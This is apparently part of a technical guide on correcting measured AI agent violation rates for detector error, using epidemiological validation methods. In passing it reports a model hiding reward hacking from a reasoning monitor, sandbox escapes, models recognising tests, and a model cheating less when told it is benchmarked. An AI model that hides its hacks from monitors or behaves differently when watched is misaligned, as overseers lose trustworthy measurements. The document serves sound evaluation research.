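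The 61% drop does not belong in this calculation because it is a drop in words, not hacks. If the number of openly discussed hacks had fallen by 61%, the shares above would imply that total hacking fell by 46%, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in suspicious solution features. The model may have discussed each hack in fewer or milder words. A keyword detector would then lose much more sensitivity than one based on the meaning of the reasoning.

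Google also examined a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. The model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout training, which supports the view that pressure on its reasoning caused the decline. An evaluator can reduce the danger by labelling predicates from code, tool calls and changes to the environment, which the agent cannot disguise just by omitting something from its reasoning.

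### Which gaps could detector error explain?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it had a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Whether detector error could explain such a drop depends on how large the drop is. In an invented example, an evaluator checks three agents against the credential rule and measures violation rates of 3.1% for the newest agent, 3.3% for the previous one and 39% for the oldest.

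A reader who does not know a detector's error rates can still calculate how unequal they would have to be to produce a gap. If there are no false positives and two models really break the rule equally often, their measured rates differ only because their sensitivities do:

lower measured rate / higher measured rate = lower sensitivity / higher sensitivity.

The next table applies this to the invented rates and to two published ones. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the share of audit transcripts in which a model seemed to recognise a test and let that affect a substantive choice. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and those scoring 6 or more counted towards the share. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, both Anthropic models.

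| Comparison | Measured rates | Sensitivity for the lower-scoring model, if 90% for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example: newest and previous agent | 3.1% and 3.3% | 85% |
| Test awareness: Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 36% and 43% | 75% |
| Invented example: newest and oldest agent | 3.1% and 39% | 7% |

Measured violation rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would not establish that the newest agent is safer than the previous one. A five-point difference in sensitivity could produce the gap, and so could a 0.2-point difference in false positive rates. Even with a perfect detector, an evaluator would need about 60,000 traces per agent to distinguish the gap from chance.

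Differential error could plausibly explain the test-awareness gap as well. Sensitivities of 90% and 75% would produce it, and the sensitivity of Fiedler's biology judges differed by more than that between two models. The gap may be real, but its size is not evidence against detector error.

A drop from 39% to 3.1% is much harder to explain by detector errors. If missed violations alone caused the drop, the detector would have to catch 90% of the oldest agent's violations and only 7% of the newest agent's. In the Gemini example, sensitivity fell only from 89% to 64%. If false positives caused the drop, the detector would have to flag more than a third of the oldest agent's compliant runs but hardly any of the newest agent's. Longer runs could have that effect if false labels were independent, but the oldest agent's runs would need to be about 16 times as long as the newest agent's.

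Detector errors could therefore distort the size of such a change, but not reverse its direction. If the detector caught 90% of the oldest agent's violations and 50% of the newest agent's, the true rates would be about 43% and 6%. The newest agent would then break the rule about one seventh as often as the oldest, rather than the measured one thirteenth.

A large measured gap between two agents can also be real within a test but misleading about ordinary use. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a tentative experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to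 53%. For detector error to explain Fable 5.2's fall, sensitivity would have had to drop by about four fifths, so the model probably cheated less when told of the test. Fable 5.2's measured rate was 23 percentage points below its predecessor's without the line and 46 points below with it, and an evaluator could not learn from better labels which figure is closer to the difference in ordinary use.

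## Which traces should people check to learn the error rates?

An evaluator needs the detector's error rates to correct a measured violation rate, and needs separate error rates for each agent to compare two agents. Epidemiologists estimate such rates with a validation substudy. They apply an easy but error-prone measurement to everyone in a study, apply a better one (the reference) to a smaller group, and compare the two. In an agent evaluation, the error-prone measurement is the detector-based verdict, and the reference is usually a human reviewer's judgement. The traces that get both make up the validation sample.

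When companies use algorithms to identify patient outcomes from health records or insurance claims, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to check the algorithms' classifications. Its 2024 guidance describes checking every patient, checking everyone the algorithm put in one category, or estimating the algorithm's error rates from a sample. Checking every patient is the most rigorous option but may not be feasible in a large study.

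Investigators can select a validation sample at random, based on the error-prone measurement, or based on the true value. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that this choice determines which error rates they can validly estimate.

### At random, by verdict or by known truth

In the earlier example of 1,000 traces, the evaluation flagged 97, including 40 of the 50 real violations. Its sensitivity was 80%, its false positive rate 6% and its precision 41%. This section also uses the missed share, the share of unflagged traces that are real violations. In the example, it is 10 of 903, or 1.1%. Epidemiologists usually report one minus this share, the negative predictive value.

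The table shows what reviewers could learn from reading 200 traces.

| How reviewers choose the 200 traces | Real violations expected | Rates the sample gives directly | Needed for the other rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the 1,000 | 10 | all four | nothing |
| By verdict: all 97 flagged, 103 unflagged | 41 | precision, missed share | share of all traces flagged |
| By known truth: 100 planted violations, 100 clean traces | 100 | sensitivity, false positive rate | true violation rate |

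A random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it contains few violations. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients would include about ten with the disease, and if the algorithm found nine of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 60% to over 99%.

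Sampling by verdict lets reviewers concentrate on flagged traces, which contain most of the violations. Precision and the missed share stay valid for any mix of flagged and unflagged traces, because each is calculated within one verdict group. Sensitivity uses both groups, so calculating it from the raw counts can give the wrong answer. In a hypothetical study described by Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients and find 49 real cases among the flagged patients and 3 among the unflagged. The raw sensitivity is 49 of 52, or 94%. But the 49 cases represent 98 among all 100 flagged patients, and the 3 missed cases represent 60 among all 1,000 unflagged patients, so the sensitivity is really 98 of 158, or 62%.

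The same reweighting works for any detector. If τ is the share of all traces flagged, P the precision and m the missed share, then

sensitivity = P × τ / [P × τ + m × (1 − τ)]

false positive rate = (1 − P) × τ / [(1 − P) × τ + (1 − m) × (1 − τ)].

For a sample chosen by known truth, the evaluator needs traces whose status is certain in advance. For example, the evaluator can plant a violation of the deletion rule by taking a run with an approved deletion and removing the approval. Because the evaluator decides how many violations to plant, the sample doesn't measure how common violations are or the detector's precision.

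Planted violations may also be too easy to detect. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which select sick and healthy people separately tend to include clearer cases than doctors see in practice, a problem called spectrum bias. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unapproved deletions when the operator said nothing, but only 60% when the operator wrote "fine by me" about another matter. An evaluator who plants only the first kind will measure 95% sensitivity, but if 70% of real violations are of the second kind, the detector's actual sensitivity is about 70%.

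Planting violations in traces may still be the only practical way to study sensitivity when real violations are very rare. At a true violation rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read 50,000 random traces to find about 50 violations. It makes sense to plant several kinds of violation and report the sensitivity for each kind.

### What reviewers miss if they check only flagged traces

Checking only the flagged traces reveals the detector's precision but not its sensitivity. In the running example, reviewers would read 97 traces, confirm 40 violations and correctly put precision at 41%. But they wouldn't know how many of the other 903 traces contained violations, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 4%, if all of them did, to 100%, if none did.

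Epidemiologists call the resulting error partial verification bias. In *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*, Begg and Greenes (1983) warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Medical researchers sometimes have to leave cases unverified. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) describe scans for the spread of cancer, where doctors can biopsy only the spots that show up. Agent evaluators rarely face this limit, because a reviewer can open an unflagged trace as easily as a flagged one.

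Even so, the bias has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias, unrecognised by the investigators, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies. Validation studies still report precision most often. Of 19 covered by *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, 17 reported precision, 14 sensitivity and 12 specificity.

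Begg and Greenes' correction uses the checked cases to estimate how many unchecked cases with the same verdict are real violations, as in the reweighting above. It requires some checked cases in both verdict groups and assumes that the choice of cases to check within each group was effectively random. If reviewers open the most alarming flagged traces first and stop when time runs out, even their precision figure will probably be too high. A program that draws traces at random within each group avoids this problem. If something other than the verdict influenced the choice, de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which uses all recorded information about a case to fill in its missing reference label several times, but cannot correct for influences nobody recorded.

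### A handful of missed violations can decide the estimate

Even a correct formula gives unstable results when reviewers find very few missed violations. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use the example of 500 people screened for cancer. The scan looks normal for 400 of them, and 40 of those have a biopsy anyway. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 57% if the biopsies find five cancers, 77% if they find two, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none.

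They found the same fragility in a published study of a test for cervical cancer. Of its 435 participants, 122 received the reference examination, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%. A study of heart scans in 14,273 patients included 32 missed cases and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%. With 25 missed cases it would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The stability of the estimate therefore depends less on the total number of patients than on the number of missed cases among those checked.

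If reviewers of the database agent read all 97 flagged traces and 97 random unflagged ones, they would find about one missed violation on average. About a third of the time they would find none and estimate a sensitivity of 100%. If they found two, the estimate would be 68%. Once reviewers have read every flagged trace, any further reading should therefore go to unflagged ones.

They can also focus on the traces most likely to contain missed violations. The company might split the unflagged traces by whether the agent ran a script or a delete command, sample more heavily from those where it did, and weight the results by the size of each group. If the server keeps a complete record of lost tables, code can rule out every trace in which no table was lost, and reviewers may have time to read all the rest.

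Checking traces in waves makes it easier to choose which ones to check. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* describes a study in which researchers chose 100 of 1,000 patients for chart review and revised their sampling plan and review tools over three waves. An evaluator could use a first wave to learn which kinds of trace the detector gets wrong. If reviewers' interpretation of the rule changes between waves, they need to recheck the earlier traces.

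### The SafeManip audit

Huang and colleagues audited the monitor used in SafeManip, their robot benchmark, on recordings of people operating the robots. Each case was one safety rule checked in one recording, so the audit does not give error rates for whole runs. A reviewer examined all 81 cases the monitor had flagged and 19 it had marked as satisfied, and agreed with the monitor on all 100.

The reviewer checked every flagged case, so precision on these recordings was 100%, with no sampling error, provided the reviewer was right. The evidence about missed violations is much weaker. Even if the 19 satisfied cases had been a random sample, up to about 15% of all satisfied cases could still be missed violations, at 95% confidence.

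In the kitchen tasks, the monitor flagged 0.73% of cases. If 15% of the remaining cases had contained a violation, its sensitivity would have been below 5%. A figure that low is unlikely, since the recordings show people completing the tasks successfully, but the audit doesn't rule it out. To show that the monitor caught at least half of the violations, the reviewer would have had to read about 400 random satisfied cases from the kitchen tasks without finding a violation. Huang and colleagues describe the 19 cases as a small spot-check.

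The review screen showed the reviewer the monitor's verdict and a timeline of each predicate next to the video. This helps a reviewer find out why the monitor reached its verdict, but it may also encourage the reviewer to agree with it. Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the verdict avoid this problem.

Huang and colleagues also used the 100 cases to test the monitor's settings. Since 81 of these cases were violations, a monitor that flagged every case would have agreed with the reviewer 81% of the time. They therefore also counted how many verdicts changed across 6,680 cases. Changing six of the seven thresholds made no difference. For the seventh, the tolerance for forbidden contact, agreement stayed at 100% up to the chosen setting of 20 frames, or one second, and fell to 75% at 40 frames.

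The audit covered human demonstrations, while the benchmark's published violation rates are for robot control models. Precision could be higher on the models' runs because real violations are probably more common there, or lower because failed grasps and retries may trigger false alarms. To find out, auditors could check a random sample of the models' runs.

The result also doesn't carry over to detectors that have to interpret their input. SafeManip reads its predicates directly from the simulator. Huang and colleagues note that a real robot would have to estimate them from noisy sensors, and that its developers would need to measure how much less reliable this made the monitor. The same applies to a language model that classifies whether a chat message was an approval.

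### Samples from the same evaluation or from elsewhere

A validation sample can be internal, drawn from the traces under evaluation, or external, drawn from another source such as a benchmark or last year's agent. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* allows either, provided that the people in an external sample are exchangeable with those in the study. In agent evaluations, this means that the detector makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in both sets of traces.

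The FDA recommends measuring error rates within the study. If a company uses error rates from another study, they should ideally come from the same data source and a similar population, and older figures may need updating. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises comparing the two populations on the factors associated with the errors. For agents, those factors would include the length of the runs, the tools available and how operators phrase approvals.

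Precision transfers especially poorly from one set of traces to another because it depends on the violation rate as well as the detector. *Development of algorithms for identifying patients with Crohn's disease* measured the precision of an algorithm that finds the disease in insurance claims, but only at a single specialist centre. According to the paper, precision may be lower in ordinary practice, where fewer patients have the disease. Likewise, an evaluator who measures precision on a test set full of attacks and applies it to everyday runs will likely overestimate precision, because violations are rarer in those runs.

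The next table shows the effect on the database agent. The detector's sensitivity stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 6% throughout. The last column gives the violation rate the evaluator would estimate using the precision (41%) and missed share (1.1%) from the original 1,000 traces.

| True violation rate | Share flagged | Actual precision | Estimate with the old precision and missed share |
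|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 12% | 3.8% |
| 5% (as in the original traces) | 9.7% | 41% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 77% | 9.5% |

The borrowed figures pull every estimate towards 5%. An agent that became five times safer would seem to have improved by only a quarter, and one that became four times as dangerous would seem slightly less than twice as dangerous.

Lee and colleagues explain that the share of correct answers depends on the data set, while how the judge responds to a correct or incorrect answer may not change if the model and prompt stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity describe only how the judge responds, but precision also depends on the share of correct answers.

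This makes it safer to reuse published values for sensitivity and the false positive rate, but some risk remains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judges may also respond to features such as length and style. Language can matter too, as it did for SpecGuard. An evaluator who starts with published error rates should therefore check them on an internal sample.

To compare agents, evaluators need a separate validation sample for each one. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* explains that in epidemiology, too, the validity of the estimates depends on whether investigators validate each comparison group separately.

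### Should reviewers label steps or whole traces?

A violation rate is a fraction of traces, so the error rates used to correct it must also be per trace. As shown earlier, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per step may flag anywhere from 1% to 50% of clean 50-step traces under the credential rule. Labelling more individual steps would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

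Step labels can also make the sample look larger than it is. Reviewers who label all 50 steps in each of 20 traces produce 1,000 labels but check only 20 verdicts. Drawing single steps at random from the whole collection favours long traces, because they contain more steps.

Sometimes a trace verdict depends on more than whether any step contains a violation. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot safety benchmark, checks every step of a run and then gives the run a single verdict. If the scene broke a rule before the robot touched anything, the monitor marks the violation, but the final verdict doesn't count it against the robot. This exclusion made no difference in the paper's experiments. It could matter for the database agent if an incident was already open when the run began.

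Step labels still help find the cause of a wrong verdict. If the evaluation flags a compliant deletion, the labels can show whether the detector missed the approval or falsely reported an earlier deletion. If the detector made no mistake, the formula is at fault. Step labels can also reveal correct verdicts that rest on a detector error.

Reviewers can save time by first judging each sampled trace against the plain-language rule. They can then label individual steps in the traces where their judgement differs from the automated verdict, and in a few where it agrees.

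### When reviewers make mistakes

Lee and colleagues treat human judgements as the truth and assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Even then, reviewers of long agent runs will sometimes be wrong, and when violations are rare, a few wrong reference labels can badly distort the detector's apparent error rates.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces contain a violation. The detector flags 160 of those 200 and 49 of the 9,800 clean traces, so its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.5%. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude if reviewers read all 10,000 traces and made different kinds of mistakes.

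| Reviewers' mistakes | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false positive rate | Apparent true violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| Miss 10% of violations, unrelated to the detector's errors | 80% | 0.66% | 1.8% |
| See a violation in 1% of clean traces, unrelated to the detector's errors | 54% | 0.50% | 3.0% |
| Accept half of the detector's false alarms | 82% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
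| Miss half of the violations the detector missed | 89% | 0.50% | 1.8% |

When reviewers overlook real violations, some of the detector's correct flags are counted as false alarms, so its specificity looks worse than it is. The apparent specificity falls only from 99.50% to 99.34%, but the apparent false positive rate rises by a third, from 0.50% to 0.66%. The relative error is larger for detectors with lower false positive rates. If the actual rate were 0.05%, the same oversights would make it appear to be about 0.21%, four times as high.

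Apparent sensitivity drops more when reviewers mistake clean traces for violations. If they mislabel 1% of the 9,800 clean traces, they add 98 false violations, almost half the number of real ones. The detector correctly leaves nearly all of these traces unflagged, so the evaluator counts them as missed violations.

In the last two rows, reviewers make some of the same mistakes as the detector, so the detector looks more accurate than it is. This can easily happen if reviewers see the detector's verdict before judging a trace, or if the agent's own account of its work misleads both the reviewers and the detector.

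Adjudication helps mainly when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two reviewers judge each trace separately, each missing 10% of violations and wrongly reporting 1% of clean traces, and a third with the same error rates decides whenever they disagree. If all three make independent errors, this process would miss 2.8% of violations and wrongly report 0.03% of clean traces. If the same misleading sentence fools all three, adjudication won't correct the mistake. Better evidence, such as the server's audit log, may help more than another reader of the same text.

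If the adjudicator re-examines only traces where the reviewer and the detector disagree, the results tend to make the detector look more accurate than it is. The adjudicator corrects reviewer mistakes that counted against the detector but never sees the traces where both made the same mistake. This bias can be avoided by having two people review the traces without seeing the detector's verdict, then sending their disagreements to the adjudicator.

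The FDA recommends standard review tools, training, and a statistic such as kappa to report how well reviewers agree. It also suggests hiding which treatment a patient received if knowing it could influence the reviewer. An evaluator comparing agents could likewise hide the agents' names, although reviewers may still recognize an agent by its writing style.

Reviewers should also apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged traces. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray, while those who passed were to get a follow-up phone call after seven to ten days. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used only X-rays as the reference and corrected for the patients who had none, they found that the share of passing patients without a fracture was below the desired 97%. The phone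 calls had made the test look more reliable for ruling out fractures. Similarly, an evaluator who compares flagged traces with the server logs but only skims the others will overlook some violations that the detector missed and overestimate its sensitivity.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Latent class models treat the true status of each trace as unknown and infer it from how several imperfect detectors agree and disagree. Hui and Walter introduced a widely used version for diagnostic tests in 1980. It needs two detectors and two sets of traces with different true violation rates.

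On one set of traces, the two detectors can produce four pairs of verdicts. The shares of the four pairs add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the true violation rate. If the detectors' error rates are the same on a second set, that set adds three more independent shares and only one unknown, its own violation rate. The six shares are then just enough to solve for the six unknowns. Three detectors on a single set also suffice, with seven independent shares and seven unknowns.

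The equations rely on conditional independence. Among traces that really break the rule, knowing that one detector raised a flag must not change the probability that the other did, and the same must hold among clean traces. For detectors 1 and 2, this gives

share flagged by both = θ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θ) × f₁ × f₂.

If the detectors make the same mistakes, the model can overestimate their accuracy because their verdicts agree. Suppose two detectors each have 80% sensitivity and a 6% false positive rate, and always return the same verdict. They both flag the same 9.7% of traces in a set with a true violation rate of 5%, and the same 20.8% in a set with a true rate of 20%. The model fits these results perfectly with error rates of zero for both detectors and violation rates of 9.7% and 20.8%.

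Language models are probably too close to this for the method to work. They learn from similar text, read the same trace and often receive the same description of a predicate. Fiedler's biology judges, for example, came from two developers, but both were much harsher on Gemma 3's correct answers than on Qwen's. Some violations are also harder for any reader to recognise, which is enough to break the assumption. With several language models, the hidden class that the method finds may be the traces that look like violations to a language model rather than the actual violations.

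Detectors that use different evidence are a better choice because they share fewer causes of error. For example, one could be a coded check of the server's audit log and the other a language model that reads the conversation. More elaborate statistical models can allow for correlated errors, but they add unknowns, so the evaluator has to supply further assumptions or data.

An evaluator who already has reference labels can test directly whether detectors' errors are independent. If two detectors each flag 57 of 950 clean traces and their errors are independent, they should have only three or four false alarms in common. If they share 40, a model that assumes independence will badly underestimate their false positive rates.

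## How is a measured rate corrected, and how uncertain is the result?

Once reviewers have labelled some traces, an evaluator can combine their labels with the detector's verdicts to estimate the true violation rate. Several formulas do this, and with about 200 labels, the margin of error can be five times as large with one formula as with another.

One example is enough to compare the correction methods. An evaluator runs a detector on 2,000 traces from an agent that breaks the rule in 2% of its runs. The detector has the error rates that Li and colleagues measured for SpecGuard on English conversations, a trace sensitivity of 96.9% and a trace false positive rate of 10.7%. On average, it flags 248 traces, including 39 of the 40 real violations. The measured rate is therefore 12.4%, and a correction should recover the true rate of 2%.

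### Solving for the true rate

If r is the measured rate, the formula for it given earlier can be rewritten as

r = f + (s − f) × θ.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

The correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), an epidemiology paper that describes the frequency of positive tests as a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Subtracting the false-alarm rate f from the measured rate removes what false alarms would produce if there were no violations. Measured rates can only range from f to s, the share of true violations detected, so dividing by s − f restores the full scale. In the example, (12.4 − 10.7) / (96.9 − 10.7) gives a corrected rate of 2.0%.

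If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the only uncertainty would come from the limited number of traces, N. The variance of the corrected rate would be r(1 − r) / [N(s − f)²], and the half-width of its 95% confidence interval would be 1.7 percentage points.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate s from some number v of violating traces and f from some number c of compliant ones. If the estimate of f is too high by a small amount, the corrected rate is too low by (1 − θ) / (s − f) times that amount. For s the multiplier is θ / (s − f). Squaring these multipliers and adding up the three independent sources of error gives

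variance = [r(1 − r)/N + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/c + θ² × s(1 − s)/v] / (s − f)².

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces both variance formulas to the 1978 paper. With 200 compliant calibration traces, the half-width rises from 1.7 to 5.2 points, so the evaluator can conclude little more than that the true rate is probably below 7%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about f. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds very little because its term is multiplied by θ², or 0.0004. Even running the detector on an unlimited number of traces would only reduce the half-width to 4.9 points.

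An evaluator who treated the estimated error rates as exact would report an uncertainty of 1.7 points, which is too small by a factor of three. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn against this practice in COVID-19 antibody surveys.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of trace. Reviewers first label a small pilot sample, for instance ten of each kind. The evaluator then aims for the ratio

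c / v = (1/r − 1) × √[f / (1 − s)].

With 200 labels and the example's error rates, this rule gives 186 compliant traces and 14 violations, with a half-width of 5.3 points, compared with 7.1 for an equal split. The rule assumes a nearly perfect detector, for which r is close to θ. Here r is six times θ, so the best split under the variance formula is even more lopsided, but the difference is small because the rule already uses only 14 violations.

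### Negative estimates

The estimator gives a negative rate whenever the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate. Suppose the detector flags 26 of the 200 compliant calibration traces, or 13%, instead of the expected 21. The corrected rate is then (12.4 − 13.0) / (96.9 − 13.0), or −0.7%. In this example, sampling error would make the estimate negative in about 22% of evaluations, even though every assumption holds. If the measured rate is above the estimated sensitivity, the corrected rate exceeds 100%.

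In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, the corrected rate depends heavily on one person's test result. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a measured rate of 5.3%. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1%, from 221 infected women, and its specificity at 96.9%, from 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With no false positives among the 32, it would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%.

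A negative estimate means that no true rate could have produced the measured rate with those values of s and f. This may be due to chance, or the error rates may come from traces on which the detector behaves differently. Evaluators usually report zero in such cases, but that is not evidence that the agent never breaks the rule. The upper end of the interval matters more. An evaluator who averages results over many agents should keep the negative estimates, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

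### Detectors that barely separate the two kinds of trace

The standard error has s − f in its denominator, so it grows quickly as sensitivity approaches the false positive rate. If the detector in the example caught 50% of violations, the half-width would be about 11 points. At 20%, it would be about 47 points, which is too wide to be useful. When s equals f, the formula divides by zero because the measured rate doesn't depend on the true violation rate.

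No choice of interval can repair this, because the verdicts contain almost no information about θ.

### An interval that works with few labels

The simplest 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this interval, suggested by Rogan and Gladen, is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. For example, if reviewers find no false alarms among 30 compliant traces, the formula treats f as zero with no uncertainty.

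Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It takes four steps:

1. Add about two flagged and two unflagged traces to the 2,000 (precisely, 1.92 of each for a 95% interval). Add one flagged and one unflagged trace to each calibration group.
2. Recalculate r, s, f and the Rogan–Gladen estimate from these adjusted counts.
3. Shift the estimate by 2 × 1.96² × [θ × s(1 − s)/v − (1 − θ) × f(1 − f)/c], again with the adjusted values.
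4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the variance formula, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose the detector flags 248 of the 2,000 traces, 21 of 200 compliant calibration traces and 97 of 100 violating ones. The plain estimate is 2.2%. The adjusted counts give 1.9%, and the shift lowers that to 1.5%. With a half-width of 5.2 points, the interval runs from 0% to 6.7% after negative values are cut off. It is too wide to tell a fairly safe agent from a bad one, but it excludes the measured rate of 12.4%.

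Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at the few rates where the judge's errors roughly cancelled.

### Prediction-powered inference

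An evaluator can also correct the measured rate without estimating s and f. Reviewers label a random sample of n traces, and the evaluator calculates how far the detector was off on average in that sample:

estimate = measured rate on the other traces + average of (label − verdict) in the labelled sample,

where labels and verdicts are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the average error the rectifier. If reviewers label 200 of the 2,000 traces and find 4 violations where the detector flagged 25 traces, the average error is (4 − 25)/200, or −10.5 points. The estimate is 12.4% − 10.5%, or 1.9%.

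It is unbiased because the detector's average error is the same, apart from chance, in the labelled and the unlabelled traces. Its variance is

r(1 − r)/(N − n) + variance of (label − verdict)/n.

In the example, this gives a half-width of 4.5 points. That is more than double the 1.9 points the evaluator would get by ignoring the detector and its 1,800 additional verdicts and reporting the share of violations among the 200 labels.

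This happens because the detector is wrong much more often than the agent breaks the rule. A random sample of 200 traces contains about 4 violations, give or take 2, so an estimate from labels alone is typically off by about 1 percentage point. The same sample contains about 21 false alarms, give or take 4, and the rectifier adds that larger fluctuation to the estimate. As a rough guide, untuned prediction-powered inference beats labels alone only when wrong verdicts are rarer than violations.

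*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the verdicts a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = share of violations in the labelled sample + λ × (measured rate on the other traces − measured rate in the labelled sample).

With λ = 0, the evaluator uses the labels alone, and with λ = 1 the formula is the untuned version above. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, since the two measured rates are equal on average, so the evaluator can choose the value that minimises the variance:

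λ = [(N − n)/N] × covariance of label and verdict / variance of verdict.

In the example, the best λ is about 0.14. A flagged trace has a 15.6% chance of being a violation and an unflagged one a 0.07% chance, so each extra flag raises the expected number of violations by about 0.155. The factor (N − n)/N reduces this to 0.14. If the labelled sample contained proportionally fewer flags than the rest, it probably also contained too few violations, and the correction adds back a small amount for each missing flag.

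Tuning λ brings the half-width down to 1.8 points, only a tenth of a point less than using the labels alone. With large samples, tuning cannot give a wider interval than the labels alone, because λ falls towards zero as the detector gets worse.

### Weighting flagged and unflagged traces by their shares

The true rate is also the sum of the violations among flagged traces and those among unflagged ones. With τ for the share of traces flagged, P for the precision and m for the missed share,

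θ = τ × P + (1 − τ) × m.

The evaluator knows τ, the share of traces flagged, from the 2,000 verdicts. Hand-checking some flagged and some unflagged traces gives estimates of P, the share of flagged traces that are violations, and m, the share of unflagged traces that are violations. In the example, flagged traces contribute 1.94 percentage points to the corrected rate (12.4% × 15.6%), and unflagged traces contribute 0.06 (87.6% × 0.07%).

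Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this estimator from a general theory of how precise an estimate can be. They prove that if the labelled traces are a random sample, it has the same large-sample variance as the best-tuned prediction-powered estimate, and no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. Its uncertainty is therefore the same 1.8 points. A random sample of 200 contains only about 25 flagged traces, too few to estimate the detector's precision well, and about 175 unflagged ones, nearly all compliant.

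The real gain comes from choosing which traces to label. If reviewers read 100 random flagged traces and 100 random unflagged ones, the variance is

τ² × P(1 − P)/100 + (1 − τ)² × m(1 − m)/100 + (P − m)² × τ(1 − τ)/N,

and the half-width falls to 1.0 point. On paper, the best division of 200 checks would be 132 flagged and 68 unflagged, but that would save only another 0.05 points.

| Method | Traces that reviewers label | Approximate 95% half-width |
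|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 200 compliant, plus some violations to estimate sensitivity | 5.2 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 200 at random | 4.5 points |
| Labels alone | 200 at random | 1.9 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 200 at random | 1.8 points |
| Weighting by verdict | 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 1.0 point |

These figures come from putting the true values of θ, s and f into the variance formulas, and they are only rough for real samples. For instance, when reviewers find 4 violations in 200 random traces, the exact 95% interval is 0.5% to 5.0%, while the variance formula gives 0.1% to 3.9%.

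The weighted estimate does not depend on the detector being accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping outputs by a model's stated confidence, which is used only to form the groups. But if the traces to be labeled are not drawn at random within each group, the labels put only loose bounds on the overall rate. If reviewers find 16 violations in 200 traces that they picked themselves, the rate among all 2,000 could be anything from 0.8%, if none of the other 1,800 are violations, to 90.8%, if all of them are.

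*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a more elaborate design. It divides cases into groups, oversamples the cases in each group that are most likely to be misclassified, and uses weights to correct for the oversampling. The ideal sampling probabilities depend on the true labels, which aren't yet known, so a design can only approximate them.

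### When reviewers find no missed violation

The half-width of 1.0 point is the only figure in the table that an evaluator should not take at face value. A random sample of 100 unflagged traces contains 0.07 missed violations on average, so reviewers will find none about 93% of the time. The estimated missed share and its estimated variance are then both zero. If 16 of the 100 flagged traces are real violations, the formula gives an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%, which treats the detector as known to miss nothing.

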